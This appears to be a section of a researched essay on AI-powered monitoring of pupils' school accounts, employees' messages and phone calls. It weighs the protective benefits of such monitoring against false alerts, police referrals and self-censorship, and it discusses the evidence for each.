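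Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. This protects messages only on the user's own computer, since the person at the other end may be running a different program. Wearable recorders raise the same problem in conversation. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, which makes a wristband that transcribes what its wearer hears and says. The wearer has chosen to use it, but a colleague across the table may not know what it does.

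Google's scam detection for Pixel phones shows that software can monitor calls without reporting them. If the owner turns it on, it analyses calls live on the phone and warns the owner if the caller talks like a fraudster. Google says the audio stays on the phone. The warning could keep an elderly man from losing his savings, and the monitoring does little harm to honest callers.

There is little evidence on how these devices affect conversation. Karpa's respondents in Kazakhstan did not become more open when he promised them encryption, so a promise that recordings stay on the device may not reassure everyone either.

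### Software that reads pupils' accounts

American schools have monitored private writing on a large scale for years. Gaggle's software reads what pupils write or search for on school laptops, and on their own devices when they log into a school account. About 1,500 school districts with six million pupils use it, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press. More than 7,000 schools or districts used products from its competitor GoGuardian in 2021.

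Gaggle's algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. If they think it may be serious, they alert the school. In an emergency they phone the school, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the child. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils, but only six mentioned human reviewers. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock.

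The investigation began when reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what Gaggle was flagging, and staff accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 private documents that had no password. Pupils had written about depression, eating disorders and heartbreak, and at least six had written things that could reveal to staff that they were gay or transgender. Schools that collect such writing to protect pupils also have to keep it private, and the district failed to do so.

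Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils in a year, about one in ten. If the alerts fell on pupils at random, about a third would get at least one over four years of high school. The true share is lower because the alerts don't fall at random, but the risk is still far higher than the risk that OpenAI will refer an ordinary ChatGPT user to the police. At one arts school, about a quarter of the pupils triggered an alert, including a girl whose short story contained a mildly violent scene. A pupil there who tones down her fiction is responding to a real risk.

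Many alerts are mistaken. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, and homework caused over 200 of them (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). One pupil said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". She and other student journalists and artists have sued the district.

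A mistaken or exaggerated alert can have severe consequences. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican" replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it. According to her family's lawsuit, the police arrested her that morning, strip-searched her and held her overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so much of the fault lies with the law and the adults who applied it.

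Deleting a draft may not keep a pupil from being flagged. Lurye describes two Florida pupils who typed something threatening about a teacher and then erased it. A rival program, Lightspeed Alert, had already detected the text, and staff took them away within minutes. A pupil on such a system has to censor herself before she types, whereas a social media user who thinks better of a post can usually delete it in time.

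### What pupils say they hold back

Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, stopped googling anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, when she found out about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she told reporters. A school counsellor in Vancouver said that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". These two accounts describe pupils going silent or moving to another channel, but they can't show how common either response is.

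In a 2021 national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, 60% of pupils said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew the school might be monitoring them, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). In CDT's survey a year later, about half agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for, according to Education Week (2022). Over six in ten pupils with a learning difference or a physical disability felt unable to be open, according to CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022).

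These numbers are large, but they are self-reported, and a pupil who would never have confided in a school account can still say yes. Some of what pupils hold back, such as insults, is also what schools would want them to hold back. CDT's surveys would be more informative if they asked the same questions of pupils in schools without monitoring.

The share of pupils who held back did not rise between 2021 and 2022, though the comparison is rough. However, CDT (2024) found that pupils had become more uncomfortable with monitoring over the previous year, although fewer pupils and teachers said schools had reported incidents to the police. CDT's latest report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), again covers monitoring and draws on a survey of 1,030 pupils in the last four years of school. Yearly surveys of that size can detect large shifts in attitudes, but they do not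 record what pupils type.

### When an alert leads to help

The best argument for school monitoring is that some children want an adult to notice. In a district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used a school account to write what they could not safely say aloud, because they knew staff would read it. The district's former superintendent called it "that student's way of asking for help".

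Counsellors in Vancouver describe less dramatic benefits. One receives three or four alerts a month, and for about half of them the district immediately contacts the parents, who often didn't know that anything was wrong. Another welcomes even false alarms, because they give her a reason to meet a pupil she doesn't know. Gaggle's chief executive says a school laptop is the wrong place for unlimited self-expression, since the school will be "held liable" if a threat turns out to be real.

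Nobody knows how many deaths or attacks school monitoring software prevents. A 2023 review by RAND, an American research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. One of its researchers, Benjamin Boudreaux, points out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor.

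In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations of children. These may have saved some of the children's lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center says many children remember such examinations as traumatic. A pupil who sees a friend taken away also has a reason to stop writing about despair.

No single district could measure whether its software saves lives. If 7 pupils in 100,000 died by suicide each year, a district of 22,000 would have one or two deaths a year on average, and the number would vary by chance. Among Gaggle's six million pupils, there would be about 420 deaths a year. By comparing districts that adopted the software at different times, researchers could detect even a 10% fall within a few years. They could also check whether fewer pupils sought out a counsellor after their school adopted it.

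### Messages and calls at work

Employers have long been able to open a worker's email, and software now lets them analyse all of it. Aware, an American company whose customers have included Walmart and Starbucks, built models that score messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams for mood and for risks such as bullying. In 2024 it told CNBC that it had data on about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. Its chief executive said that its mood-tracking tool did not name individuals, but that another tool could if a client wanted to find an extreme threat.

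Call-centre supervisors used to listen to a few calls a month. Speech software can transcribe every call and score it for tone, banned phrases and whether the worker kept to the script. Workers who know this may say what they think will score well, as job applicants do when an AI assesses them. EU law bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, but under the European Commission's guidance the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text.

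Workplace scanning is most troubling when it targets complaints about the employer. In 2022 *The Intercept* reported that Amazon was planning an internal chat app that would block words such as "union", "pay raise" and "restrooms". Amazon said it had not approved the app and that, if it did, the app would screen only offensive words. American law protects workers who discuss pay or a union with one another. A list like this would have encouraged them to use algospeak, replacing blocked words with coded terms. If a model could recognize those terms too, workers would have had to move these conversations to their own phones.

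Employers have good reasons to watch some messages. A junior employee whose manager sends her sexual remarks may fear complaining, and software could find the remarks without her having to report them. Banks must by law keep and supervise their staff's business messages, partly to detect fraud and insider trading. Highly paid staff still avoided these rules, though they are lawful and well known. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business paid $200 million after its employees, including senior supervisors, discussed business by text message and WhatsApp. American regulators have since fined dozens of other firms.

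Bankers' WhatsApp messages are good, direct evidence that people at work take conversations to unmonitored channels. They are weaker evidence of fear, since many bankers probably used WhatsApp because their clients did, and would have used it even without monitoring.

There is little direct evidence on how staff change their wording. There seems to be no published experiment that told some employees, but not others, that AI would read their Slack messages, though one would be simple to run. The closest evidence comes from Koustuv Saha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025), he writes that some people in his research posted less and showed less emotion once they knew that someone was monitoring their social media. Some also chose more "appropriate" language.

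One study examined the Facebook posts of more than 300 volunteers, largely office workers, over an average of 82 months before they gave researchers access and five months after. It compared what they posted with what their past behaviour predicted. People who scored high on cognitive ability and low on neuroticism (a tendency to worry) cut back at once, while those who scored high on openness posted more. Because the study measured real posts, it is better evidence than a survey, and it suggests that a drop in posting among some people can hide an increase among others. But the researchers were academics who could not sack anyone, and Facebook use may have been changing for other reasons.

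Other research has studied the effects of monitoring on work more than on speech. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring increased stress but did not improve performance. Employers therefore have a weaker case for reading messages to raise productivity than for reading them to catch harassment.

### Choice, consequence and age

Some people can escape monitoring more easily than others. A European who objects to scanning can move to an encrypted app, at least under the rules in force in December 2026. A pupil can use her own phone if she has one, so poorer children, who more often depend on a school laptop, are watched most. Even a personal phone may not avoid monitoring, since 40% of teachers told CDT in 2023 that their school also monitored pupils' own devices (Education Week, 2023). A bank employee can leave the job, but another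 bank will have the same duty to monitor.

Schauer's reasoning implies that self-censorship will be greatest in schools. A pupil is quite likely to trigger an alert, and her parents, teachers and sometimes the police may hear of it. An office worker is probably less likely to be singled out, but she can lose her income, so she has reason to be careful about a few subjects, such as her boss or a union. A phone user has only a tiny chance of being falsely accused, particularly if companies scan only for known images, but the accusation would be ruinous.

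Students' age makes monitoring in schools worse. The girl in Tennessee was 13, and teenagers often say outrageous things to friends to find out how they sound. Alexa Manganiotis, a 16-year-old who investigated Lightspeed for her school newspaper, thinks teenagers face harsher consequences than adults for what they write. But adults have a duty to protect children that they don't have towards colleagues, and a parent who reads a child's diary in an emergency is not usually abusing their authority. Referring a flagged student to a counsellor fits that duty far better than jailing them.

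### A generation raised under monitoring

Boudreaux worries that constant surveillance would make it hard for children to develop a private life, with room for mistakes and painful feelings. Saha predicts that people who feel observed will become less honest even with AI tools they find useful. Both predictions are plausible, but no study has followed monitored children into adulthood. Most American pupils got school laptops only after 2020, and a child who was six in 2020 will not turn 18 until 2032.

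The closest long-term evidence comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring areas where the Stasi had more or fewer informers. Years after reunification, people from the more heavily watched areas trusted other people and public institutions less and earned less. But Stasi informers were often friends and colleagues, and the state could ruin a career over a joke. Being betrayed by a friend probably damages trust in people more than being flagged by Gaggle does.

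Monitored children might instead learn to write blandly on school accounts and frankly everywhere else, much as adults have long written more carefully at work than in letters home. This would be mostly harmless for a teenager with her own phone and a friend to write to, but much worse for a child whose only computer is the school's. Researchers could find out which is happening by following pupils from monitored and unmonitored districts into their twenties and asking whom they confide in and how willing they are to disagree in public.
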